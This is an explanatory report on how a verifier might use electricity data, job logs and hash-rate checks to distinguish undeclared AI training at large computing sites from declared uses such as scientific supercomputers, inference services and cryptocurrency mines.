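# Explaining large power loads at computing sites: how AI training could be told apart from declared uses

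## Why a large power load needs an explanation

A large computing site can draw tens of megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city, for many ordinary reasons. Universities and weather services run supercomputers. Cryptocurrency mines, film-rendering farms, companies that rent out chips by the hour, and services that answer people's questions with AI models also need a lot of power. Other sites train new AI models. A government that wants to limit or track the training of the largest models has to tell those sites from the rest, even when their operators don't want it to.

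A site's operator runs it and controls its hardware and software. A verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator, an inspectorate or another state, that checks what the operator says. The operator states what the site is used for (the declared use), and the verifier is concerned about undeclared training, which means training an AI model without reporting it.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the usual reasons for restricting AI training: heavily trained models might help criminals find and exploit software flaws, and companies or countries racing each other have an incentive to skimp on testing even when all of them would rather be careful. Some rules already depend on how much computation a training run uses. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic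 operations, and California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶. Such rules are of little use unless someone can check compliance. Shavit assumes an operator who would gladly break the rule, but only while still appearing to comply, and a plausible declared use would help such an operator keep up that appearance.

Electricity use is a useful signal for a verifier because training requires power and utilities already meter it. A meter reading also reveals far less about a company's models and data than an inspection of its computers would. But it doesn't show what the chips are computing, and large loads are common. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, compiled data on 403 American sites of the largest class and put their average power capacity at 40 MW. A verifier who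 treated every load of that size as suspicious would flag hundreds of sites in the United States alone.

### Training and inference

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training improves the weights by repeating one step thousands or millions of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of data through the model and measure how wrong its output is. In the backward pass, they work back through the model to calculate how a small change to each weight would alter the error. A large run splits the data or the model across thousands of chips, so the chips must then exchange results over the interconnect, the fast network that joins them inside the site. Finally, the chips adjust the weights, which is called the weight update, and the next step begins. Because the chips compute at the same time and then wait for each other, a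 training site's power draw can rise and fall roughly once a second, a rhythm called the iteration cadence.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, and it has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy, much as the forward pass does in training. During decode, the model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The chips must fetch weights from memory again for each new token, so their arithmetic units are idle for much of decode. Inference has no backward pass and doesn't change the weights.

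Training and inference are harder to separate than those definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the chips then compute a weight update. The whole procedure is training, but the chips spend much of the running time generating text, and their activity during that time looks like inference.

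Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips built for parallel arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Their work is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token of training data: two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 42 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two FLOP per weight per token.

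### A 50 MW site in chips and FLOP

A megawatt is a million watts and measures how fast a site uses energy. Fifty megawatts would supply about 40,000 American homes. Dividing a site's power by the power each accelerator needs gives the number of accelerators it can run. Multiplying that number by the useful FLOP each one performs per second, and by the number of seconds, gives the amount of training the site could do.

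Nvidia's H100 was the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024. It draws up to 700 watts by itself, and about 1.4 kW with its share of the server, network and cooling. Its peak rate in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Real runs lose time to memory access and communication between chips, so a reasonable assumption is 40% of peak, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

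Nvidia's GB200 system, which went into new AI sites in large numbers from 2025, changes both the power and the speed per accelerator. A rack of 72 accelerators draws around 130 kW, or 1.8 kW each, and cooling and electrical losses raise this to about 2.2 kW. Each accelerator has a peak 16-bit speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so running at the same 40% of peak gives 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

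| Step | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per accelerator, with overhead | 1.4 kW | 2.2 kW |
| Accelerators on 50 MW | about 35,700 | about 22,700 |
| Useful FLOP per second, each | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Useful FLOP per second, whole site | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Seconds in 90 days | 7.8 × 10⁶ | 7.8 × 10⁶ |
| FLOP in 90 days | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 days | 5 days |
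| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 days | 51 days |

So a 50 MW site, which is not unusually large, could pass the European threshold in about a week and the Californian one within about three months. These figures are rounded, and the 40% is the least certain of them. A badly run job might get half of that, while training in 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the peak speed of either chip. The estimate is accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is enough to justify asking what the site is used for. It also assumes that the site is full of accelerators and that all of them are training. A mine full of machines that can only compute a cryptocurrency hash would draw the same 50 MW and train nothing.

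### Two questions about a declaration

Suppose the operator of the 50 MW site declares an inference service. The verifier has to ask whether the service is real, and then whether it accounts for the whole load.

A declared use can be real without accounting for a site's whole power load. Suppose a site draws 50 MW, and its operator truthfully describes a service that has paying customers, returns sensible answers and keeps proper accounts, but needs only 30 MW. The other 20 MW could power about 14,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 20 days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 200. With GB200s, the times fall to 13 and 127 days. Checking the customers more thoroughly would not show how the other 20 MW is used.

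The second question is also harder, because it calls for a sum. The verifier needs a figure for everything the site consumed and an estimate of what the declared work ought to have consumed, and then has to decide whether the difference matters. An error of only 10% on 50 MW is 5 MW. That is room for some 3,600 H100s, which would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 81 days. (How far energy totals alone can settle this is a problem in its own right.)

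In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction more formally, separating checks that declared uses are accurate from what they call compute accounting, which means checking that a known site has no large undeclared use. They add a further task, making sure that no hidden sites exist, which cannot be completed through work at known sites alone.

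### What operators must report in late 2026

Governments have started asking large computing sites about their electricity use, mostly because they worry about the grid, household bills and emissions. The European Union has the most established reporting duty. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report each year their total energy use and the energy used by the computing equipment itself. They must also state whether the site's type is "enterprise", "colocation" or "co-hosting". These types describe who owns the servers and who uses them, so a training cluster and a payroll system could both be "enterprise". The Commission and the member states keep each site's figures confidential and publish only aggregates, so a foreign verifier would not see the figures for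 a particular site.

The United States is moving towards something similar. In March, the Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026), which collects the country's energy statistics, launched three voluntary pilot surveys covering 196 companies. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, reports that the agency announced plans for a mandatory survey in April. The EIA issued its formal proposal on 27 November. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would cover about 1,400 sites with a computing capacity of 1 MW or more, once a year from 2027. The notice does not specify whether answering would be compulsory, and it lists no questions, referring only to "operational characteristics". The 1 MW threshold is sensible for training, because a megawatt of H100s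 running for a year performs about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Grid regulators use a much higher threshold. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, to file standards and registration rules for "computational loads" by the end of 2026. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (FERC, 2026), quotes NERC's proposed definition, which is based on "power demand from information technology equipment", whatever the equipment is for. NERC (2026) has proposed registering the owners and operators of such loads. The draft standards would apply to loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states, sent separate proposals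 to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM had already proposed a registry of large users in July so that it could cut their power during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, comes a little closer to asking about use. Its proposal covers large loads of over 50 MW and classes them as computational if computing equipment accounts for at least 25 MW (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*).

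A 50 MW threshold is too high for a verifier interested in AI training, because a 45 MW site full of H100s would fall below it and could still perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

Reporting requirements may have changed again in the past week. If *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign press reports, is right, FERC has approved a rule requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry, and on 1 December Congress passed an act that requires EIA to add computing sites to one of its existing forms. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026) describes a separate bill, the Data Center Oversight Act, which would require operators to disclose ownership, energy use and water use, with fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports.

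Going by their published terms, none of these measures requires an operator to report how much of its power goes to training. The laws with FLOP thresholds don't fill this gap, because their duties fall on a model's developer, which may not be the company operating the site. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the Washington policy group ARI, urges Congress to make operators report electricity for training and inference separately. That would give verifiers a declaration to test, which they now lack at most sites.

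### Where power fits in verification proposals

Researchers who have designed complete systems for checking AI training use power data little or not at all. Shavit's design, the earliest of the three discussed here, doesn't use it. Accelerators would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep a transcript of each training run that could account for the snapshots. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, because whether a developer broke the rules depends on what code ran, and the traces of that are on the chip.

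In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues list investment in power infrastructure among the things one state can observe without another's permission. They expect such observation to show only broadly what a country is doing. To verify rules about the computations themselves, they propose that states cooperate by installing special-purpose monitoring hardware inside data centres and analysing the results at a jointly trusted site. They think this could work within a few years if states made a serious effort. They also assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to spread one training run over many small sites with little loss. If so, a search limited to 50 MW loads would miss a good deal of training.

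Baker and colleagues give the clearest use for power measurements. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features on the chips, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In the sensor layer, the verifier would re-run samples of the declared work to confirm its results and how much computation it took, add up the computation for all the declared work, and compare the sum with a total estimated from the meters. This procedure would address the second question, but it depends on knowing how much useful arithmetic a given job should get out of a given set of chips and how much power that should take. The 50 MW example assumed 40% utilisation. Baker and colleagues list estimating the real figure among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

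## Scientific supercomputers: what they run and what they can show

Of the ordinary explanations for a large load, a scientific supercomputer is usually the most public. Its owner announces the purchase years in advance. Once the machine is running, staff test it with Linpack, a benchmark that solves a huge set of linear equations, and send the result to a ranking of the world's 500 fastest machines. In June TOP500 (2026), which compiles the ranking, published core counts for these machines and power readings for most of those near the top. Seven of the top ten belong to public research centres:

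| Machine and site | Power during Linpack | Main chip | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, Shenzhen | 42.2 MW | LX2 (CPU) | 45,360 |
| Aurora, Argonne, Illinois | 38.7 MW | Intel GPU Max | 63,744 |
| Fugaku, Kobe | 29.9 MW | Fujitsu A64FX (CPU) | 158,976 |
| El Capitan, Livermore, California | 29.7 MW | AMD MI300A | 45,000 |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 24.6 MW | AMD MI250X | 38,416 |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | 15.8 MW | Nvidia GH200 | 23,536 |
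| Alps, Lugano, Switzerland | 7.1 MW | Nvidia GH200 | 10,400 |

The chip counts are the listed cores divided by the cores per chip. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores and 304 cores per processor, so it has 45,360 processors. For GPUs, the ranking counts the compute units inside each chip as cores. TOP500 reported that the same ten machines led the November list.

None of the seven reaches 50 MW, although LineShine and Aurora would come close at the site's meter, which also counts cooling. So an operator who declares a 50 MW scientific supercomputer is claiming to have one of the largest in the world, and a verifier should expect to find announcements, contracts and a benchmark score for it. Of the other three machines in the top ten, the Italian oil company Eni owns two and Microsoft owns Eagle, which has 14,400 H100s and is the only one of the ten without a power figure.

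Published node counts differ even for Frontier, a famous, open machine. Its benchmark entry implies 9,604 nodes, where a node is a server with its own processors and, here, four GPUs. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) gives 9,408 nodes, and *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) gives 9,856. The cause is probably mundane, such as spare nodes or a later expansion. But the lowest and highest counts differ by 1,792 GPUs, which could draw 1 MW at the second paper's maximum of 560 watts per GPU. A verifier who relied on published descriptions would start with an error of about 5%.

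Laboratories bought most of these machines for simulation, though the owners of Aurora, JUPITER and Alps also advertised them for AI from early on. Newer purchases are aimed much more at AI. Lux, at Oak Ridge, is the first working supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for applying AI to science (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It entered the November ranking at number 14 with AMD's MI355X, a chip that AMD sells mainly for AI, and is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Energy Department (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

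Argonne wants to build a far bigger centre, with 100,000 GPUs, according to *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026). The laboratory asked companies in July to help build it, with Nvidia as a partner and at least $6 billion of private money in the first 18 months. If those GPUs were no better than the GB200, the centre would draw about 220 MW and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days.

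### AI models trained on research machines

Researchers have openly trained large language models on these machines for years. The largest finished example below is Apertus, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in 2025. The team trained its larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 of the chips in Alps. By the six-FLOP rule, that is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat under the European threshold of 10²⁵.

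The other finished models are much smaller. On LUMI, a Finnish machine with the same AMD chips as Frontier, Silo AI and the University of Turku trained Poro, a model with 34 billion weights, on a trillion tokens (about 2 × 10²³ FLOP). A Japanese group trained a 13-billion-weight model on Fugaku with 380 billion tokens (3 × 10²²). Fugaku has no GPUs, so a verifier can't rule out training just because a machine lacks them. LineShine has no GPUs either (James, 2026, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*), yet it performed 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on a benchmark that allows lower-precision arithmetic. If training ran at half that speed, which is a guess, LineShine would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

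Researchers used two other machines to show that very large training jobs were possible, without producing a finished model. In 2023, an Oak Ridge team tested models of up to a trillion weights on Frontier, using as many as 3,072 GPUs. The largest model ran at about 32% of the chips' peak speed. At that efficiency, all of Frontier would need 25 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about eight months to reach 10²⁶. In China, a group reported in 2022 that it could train a model of 14.5 trillion weights on a new Sunway supercomputer at just over 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP at that speed would take nearly four months.

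So a site that declares itself a scientific computing centre may also train AI, and an honest declaration will often include some training. The verifier then has to find out how much training each project did, and for whom. Poro is a small example of why it matters who the training was for, since a public machine's time went partly to a private developer. Any reporting duty would fall on the developer, but the laboratory holds the records.

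### Matching 50 MW to a job log

Public scientific supercomputers keep unusually good records of their use. Scientists apply for time, a committee awards it in node-hours (one node for one hour), and the centre deducts each job's use from the award. In the United States, the INCITE programme awards about 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora through a yearly competition, and publishes the projects, their leaders and the size of each award. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) describes how applicants to open centres also list the programs they expect to run and sign agreements on permitted use. Papers reporting the finished work usually name the machine.

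The scheduler is the software that decides which job runs on which nodes. On Summit, Oak Ridge's main machine before Frontier, it recorded each job's project, user, number of nodes, and submission, start and end times. Centres already analyse such logs for their own purposes, so a verifier would mostly be asking for data that they have anyway. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) is a long study of what ran on machines funded by the US National Science Foundation, and *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) describes detailed reports that Jülich produces on individual jobs.

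Suppose the 50 MW site from the earlier example declares itself a scientific computing centre. It has room for 35,700 H100s, and with four to a node, a common arrangement in these machines, that makes about 8,900 nodes. Ninety days have 2,160 hours, so the log must account for

8,900 × 2,160 ≈ 19 million node-hours.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for each H100, one node-hour provides 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes 1.7 million node-hours, or 9% of the total, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 17 million, or 90%.

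The larger run would be very hard to hide in a quarter's records, because it would displace almost all other users and scientists would notice that they weren't getting their time. The smaller run would be easier to hide. Every centre has nodes that are idle, broken or set aside for testing, and if these come to 10% of the total, the log will have a normal gap of 1.9 million node-hours. Published awards don't close that gap. If outside competitions account for 60% of the time, as on Frontier, the remaining 7.7 million node-hours are controlled by the laboratory or go out through smaller schemes, and that is enough for four runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

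The size and duration of individual jobs help more than the total load in telling AI training apart from scientific computing. On Summit, jobs in the largest class used at least 2,765 of the 4,626 nodes and could run for up to 24 hours. Shin, Oles and colleagues (2021) found in *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* that 80% of these jobs finished in under 43 minutes. A training run lasts for weeks, so under Summit's rules it would have appeared as one project repeatedly restarting the same day-long job. A verifier could find this pattern by sorting the job log. The project's leader should then be able to produce the model, the data, and a paper or a plan for one.

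The log doesn't reliably show what each job did. Copos and Peisert note that logs often record only the program's name, which may be as uninformative as "a.out", the default that many compilers assign. Users sometimes break the rules as well. In 2014 researchers were caught mining cryptocurrency on a supercomputer belonging to the National Science Foundation. Those users were misusing the centre's machine, whereas a verifier worries that the operator itself is hiding something. Because the operator writes the log, its entries need to be supported by other evidence.

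### Power studies of supercomputer jobs

Power readings could provide some of that support. The best-documented case is Summit, where Shin and colleagues collected over 100 readings a second from each node throughout 2020 and matched them to more than 840,000 logged jobs. The machine could draw 13 MW and used 2.5 MW when idle, but averaged only 5 to 6 MW. Zhao, Rrapaj and colleagues found a similarly large gap between average and peak power at NERSC, the Energy Department's computing centre in Berkeley. A machine running a mixture of scientific jobs seems to stay well below its maximum power most of the time, so a declared research centre that stayed close to its maximum for two months would need to explain why. This is only a clue, because some simulations also draw a lot of power and the data come from just two American centres.

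The readings are also relevant to the gap in the log. Idle power on Summit was about a fifth of peak power. If the 50 MW site behaves similarly, the 10% of nodes that are supposedly idle should draw about 1 MW, but would draw about 5 MW if they were training, so the verifier is looking for a difference of 4 MW. Shin and colleagues found an average discrepancy of 11% between the sum of Summit's node sensors and the switchboard meters. At 50 MW, that would be 5.5 MW, which is larger than the difference the verifier is looking for. The discrepancy was fairly steady, though, so a verifier could measure it and subtract it, provided the operator wasn't tampering with the sensors.

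The pattern of a job's power use might show what the job was without relying on its name. In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) tried to sort Summit's jobs by this pattern. They averaged the power of about 200,000 jobs from 2021 over 10-second windows and computed 186 features for each job, mostly counts of how often its power rose or fell by various amounts. They then used clustering software to group similar jobs. After discarding groups that were too small or too mixed, they had 119 classes containing about 60,000 jobs, and they trained a classifier to assign new jobs to these classes.

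The classifier was right 93% of the time with 17 classes and 86% with all 119. It was less accurate on jobs from later months because users change their programs. When trained on nine months of data, it correctly classified 87% of the following week's jobs but only 49% of the jobs from the next three months.

A "correct" classification here is one that matches the group assigned by the clustering software. The 119 groups are shapes of power curve, not types of program. Karimi and colleagues also compared the groups with the scientific field of each project. Most machine-learning jobs were in the group with high, compute-heavy power use, as a verifier would hope, but so were most aerodynamics jobs. Flagging all 6,863 jobs in that group would therefore flag many that were not machine learning.

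Copos and Peisert came closer to identifying individual programs. They put one sensor on the power supply of a 36-node rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, recorded the current 120 times a second, and ran each of 12 scientific benchmark programs 50 times. Two programs finished too quickly to use. A classifier trained on the rest recognised three every time when nothing else was running and did well on several others, but it found only 3% of the runs of one program and constantly reported another that wasn't running. The programs it confused had flat power curves. Accuracy fell as the researchers added the recorded power of other programs to imitate a busy rack, although the classifier still recognised one heavy program among ten others with precision and recall of about 93%.

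This work, from 2015 to 2017, used a rack of CPUs, and none of the programs was an AI training run. The classifier could identify only programs it had been trained on. More importantly, nobody in any of these studies was hiding anything. Shin, Karimi and their colleagues had the operator's full cooperation and used its logs, and Copos and Peisert state that they did not consider users who try to avoid detection. These results are therefore closer to a best case than to what a verifier should expect from a hostile operator.

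### Simulations that advance in step

A more basic reason scientific jobs might look like training is that both alternate between computing and exchanging data. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and gives each node a block of them. At each step, every node calculates how its cells change over the next few seconds or minutes of simulated weather, then sends the values at the edges of its block to its neighbours. No node can go far ahead until it has received its neighbours' values. A simulation whose steps take about a second could produce a cadence very like that of training iterations.

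Shin and colleagues confirm that synchronised jobs made Summit's power swing sharply, sometimes by several megawatts within tens of seconds. The most common interval between the largest changes was about 200 seconds, much longer than the power cycle of training. This difference can't be used to tell scientific jobs from training, because the analysis used 10-second averages, which can't reveal any cycle shorter than 20 seconds. A one-second rhythm would not appear in the data even if half the jobs on Summit had one. The curves that Karimi and colleagues sorted have the same limit. Faster measurement is possible. On Frontier, *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution* used the chips' energy counters to recover brief changes that the ordinary averaged sensors smooth out.

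Until someone compares simulations and training runs at that speed, a verifier should assume that some simulations will trigger a meter designed to detect periodic loads. The verifier might be able to tell the two apart by duration, since few simulations use thousands of nodes for weeks, or by numerical precision, since many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic and training doesn't.

### Classified and unranked machines

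All of this assumes that the laboratory can share its records. El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, and runs mostly classified work. The public can learn its benchmark score, power and chip count, but not its users or job log. Its 45,000 chips each have a 16-bit peak of nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% of peak they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a week. Nuclear weapons simulation is an entirely believable explanation for El Capitan's load, but a foreign verifier would have to take it on trust.

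Chip type will be even less help at the next generation of these sites. NNSA (2026) plans two more machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, both on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which Nvidia also sells to AI companies. Mission is for classified work, and a state might allow an outside power meter and a chip count at such a site but refuse to show the log. The verifier could then set an upper limit on how much training the site could do, but for El Capitan that limit is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days, which is too high to be much use.

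Machines missing from the rankings pose a different problem. China had more than 200 systems on the TOP500 list in 2019. By June 2025 TOP500 was noting that China's participation "continues to decline", and in November 2026 China had 18 systems on the list and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). These figures don't show how many supercomputers China owns, because entry is voluntary. LineShine, for example, was unlisted until it entered in first place. The Sunway machine on which the Chinese group tested its 14.5-trillion-weight model has never been on the list, and outsiders know about it largely because scientists published papers on what they ran on it.

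Absence from the ranking is weak evidence on its own, since most commercial AI sites don't enter it either. But it does remove one of the few figures that a verifier can get in 2026 without the operator's help. Even a benchmark entry shows only that a machine of a certain size existed and could run Linpack on one occasion. The entry may not cover the whole machine. Early reports collected in *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gave LineShine about 47,000 processors, some 1,600 more than its entry implies.

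### The computers sold to Russian weapons laboratories

Governments have argued about the declared purpose of a computer before. In 1996 Russia wanted American supercomputers for its nuclear weapons laboratories, and the two governments discussed joint projects under the treaty banning nuclear tests. *Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a statement from the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that the projects would be unclassified and would not help Russia design weapons or improve the ones it had. The statement also raised concerns about whether Russia would keep to these conditions.

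In January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought American computers for its laboratories. In its *Testimony* to Congress, the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, identified four that the Californian firm Silicon Graphics had shipped to the laboratory known as Chelyabinsk-70 without the required licences. GAO (1998) mentions another 17 computers that went illegally to a Russian weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty that year and paid an $8.5 million fine.

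The rules had made this easy because, since the beginning of 1996, many buyers in Russia and China had needed no licence for civilian uses, and the exporter was responsible for judging whether a use was civilian. Congress responded by requiring companies to notify the Commerce Department before exporting fast computers to countries of concern, and the department to visit the machines after delivery. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* later examined 938 proposed exports under the new system and found that the government had let most go ahead without a licence.

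The visits could establish less than Congress had hoped. In its 1998 review, the accounting office found that they helped confirm that a computer was where the exporter had said it would be, and so helped catch or deter buyers who moved one. They did not show how the buyer was using it. An official could check the serial number on a cabinet, but could not tell by looking whether the computer had spent the previous month modeling weather or warheads. Some governments, including China's, had also refused to allow visits. To learn how a computer at a modern site had been used, an inspector would need the scheduler's log and the power readings for the whole period between visits, and would have to know that the operator had not altered either one.

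## Cryptocurrency mines and their conversion to AI hosting

A cryptocurrency mine has no job queue or committee awarding time, so it keeps no records comparable to a supercomputer's log. But its output is public, and a verifier can predict that output fairly well from the site's power draw. Most mining machines also can't train a model. Mining would therefore be one of the easier explanations to check, but since 2024 several of the largest American mining companies have been removing their machines and renting their buildings and power connections to AI companies.

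### What a bitcoin mine computes

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, records payments in a chain of blocks, and anyone may compete to add the next one. A competitor, called a miner, gathers recent payments into a block, attaches an arbitrary number, and puts a short summary of the block through a hash function called SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit number that looks random. If the output is below a target, the miner wins 3.125 new bitcoins plus the fees attached to the payments. Otherwise the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Each attempt uses a little electricity. Nobody knows a useful shortcut, so a mine's expected income depends on its hash rate, the number of attempts it makes per second.

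Since about 2013, Bitcoin miners have used specialised machines whose chips, called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), compute only Bitcoin's hash function. A common model, Bitmain's Antminer S21, computes 200 trillion hashes a second and draws 3.5 kW, so a 50 MW site could run about 14,000 of them.

Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of decimal numbers and adding up the products. SHA-256 shuffles bits and adds whole numbers, and the circuits in an ASIC miner do this in a fixed order. The miners have no hardware for multiplying decimals, no memory to hold a model's weights, and no way to run a different program, so new software can't make them train a model. If a verifier finds enough ASIC miners at a site to use all 50 MW and confirms that they are running, no power is left for training.

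### GPU mining before September 2022

Miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mostly used GPUs. Ethereum's designers had chosen a hash function that constantly reads from a dataset of several gigabytes, which removed much of the advantage of specialised chips. In the summer of 2022, its miners were making about 900 trillion attempts a second. A consumer card such as Nvidia's RTX 3070 manages around 60 million, so the network was equivalent to about 15 million of these cards. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system in which owners of the currency approve new blocks, and GPU miners lost their main source of income.

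The graphics cards used for mining can run AI software, but a site full of them would be poorly suited to training. An RTX 3070 has about a twenty-fifth of the H100's peak speed for training arithmetic and draws about a third of the power. It has 8 GB of memory, so just storing a model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take 100 cards. Miners also tended to connect each card to its computer through a very slow link, which is enough for mining but would slow the exchange of results in training. Training is still possible on these cards, but not on ASIC miners.

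Some GPU miners moved into AI long before the bitcoin companies did. CoreWeave, now one of the largest companies renting out AI chips, began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner. Ben Gagnon, who runs the former bitcoin miner Keel Infrastructure, started with a home-made Ethereum mine in his future in-laws' house in Taipei. It used ten times as much electricity as a typical home there, and Tully (2026), in *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*, recounts how the police noticed the unusual load, mistook the mine for a cannabis farm and raided it almost weekly. Tully also describes Keel's old bitcoin racks as full of GPUs, but the company mined with ASICs, so a verifier shouldn't rely on press reports to identify the type of chip.

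An operator who declared a 50 MW GPU mine today would struggle to explain it. GPUs can still mine several smaller currencies, but these pay far less than Ethereum did, and anyone with many modern accelerators could earn much more by renting them out.

### The load of a mine

ASIC miners compute guesses without waiting for one another, so a mine has no iteration cadence, and small variations average out across thousands of machines. The load is therefore nearly flat from second to second and, in ordinary conditions, from day to day.

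Miners are unusually willing to shut down when power is expensive or the grid is short of supply, because a mine that switches off for an hour loses only that hour's income. Texas has many mines. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, classes sites of 75 MW or more that can reduce demand when needed as "large flexible loads". Using ERCOT's data, the EIA projected in October 2024 that these sites would consume 54 billion kWh in 2025, about a tenth of all electricity on that grid. Texas has also long charged large users for transmission according to their demand in four 15-minute intervals, when the grid's demand peaks in each month from June to September. A mine that is off for those four intervals avoids most of the year's charge.

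Riot Platforms, a large Texas miner, reported cutting its power use by more than 95% at times of peak demand during a heatwave in August 2023. It earned $31.7 million in credits for doing so, over three times the value of the 333 bitcoins it mined that month.

A verifier should expect a declared mine in Texas to switch off almost completely on the hottest afternoons. If a 50 MW mine repeatedly drops to 2 or 3 MW, nearly all of its load is flexible. If it only drops to 20 MW, the operator should explain what was too valuable to turn off. A full drop is weaker evidence of mining than a partial drop is of some other use, because some AI sites also reduce power on request and a training run can resume from its last saved copy of the weights.

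The data are poorer outside Texas. In early 2024 the EIA estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of American electricity, a wide range that reflects how little the government knew. The agency then ordered miners to report their consumption in an emergency survey, but abandoned it within weeks, after Riot and a Texas industry group sued.

### The hash-rate check

Miners measure efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy that a machine needs for a trillion attempts. The Antminer S21 takes 17.5 J/TH, the best recent machines take under 15, and many sold around 2021 take about 30. Suppose that the 50 MW site declares itself a bitcoin mine with a fairly modern fleet, and that its power use, including fans, comes to 20 J/TH. Its hash rate should be

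50,000,000 W ÷ 20 J/TH = 2.5 million TH/s,

or 2.5 exahashes per second (EH/s), where an exahash is a million terahashes.

The next step is to estimate the hash rate of the whole network. Nobody measures this directly, but it can be calculated from the difficulty, a public number that the bitcoin software resets every 2,016 blocks so that blocks keep arriving about every ten minutes. Finding a block takes, on average, the difficulty multiplied by 2³² attempts. The current difficulty, set on 27 November, is 145.09 trillion, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). A block therefore takes about 6.2 × 10²³ attempts, so a network that finds one every 600 seconds has a hash rate of 1,038.6 EH/s.

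The site's share is 2.5 ÷ 1,038.6, or 0.24%. The network creates 450 bitcoins a day from 144 blocks, so the site should earn 1.08 of them. Fees recently added 0.61%, which brings the daily total to 1.09 bitcoins. That is worth about $65,000 at BTC Mining Markets' closing price for the previous period, $59,864.

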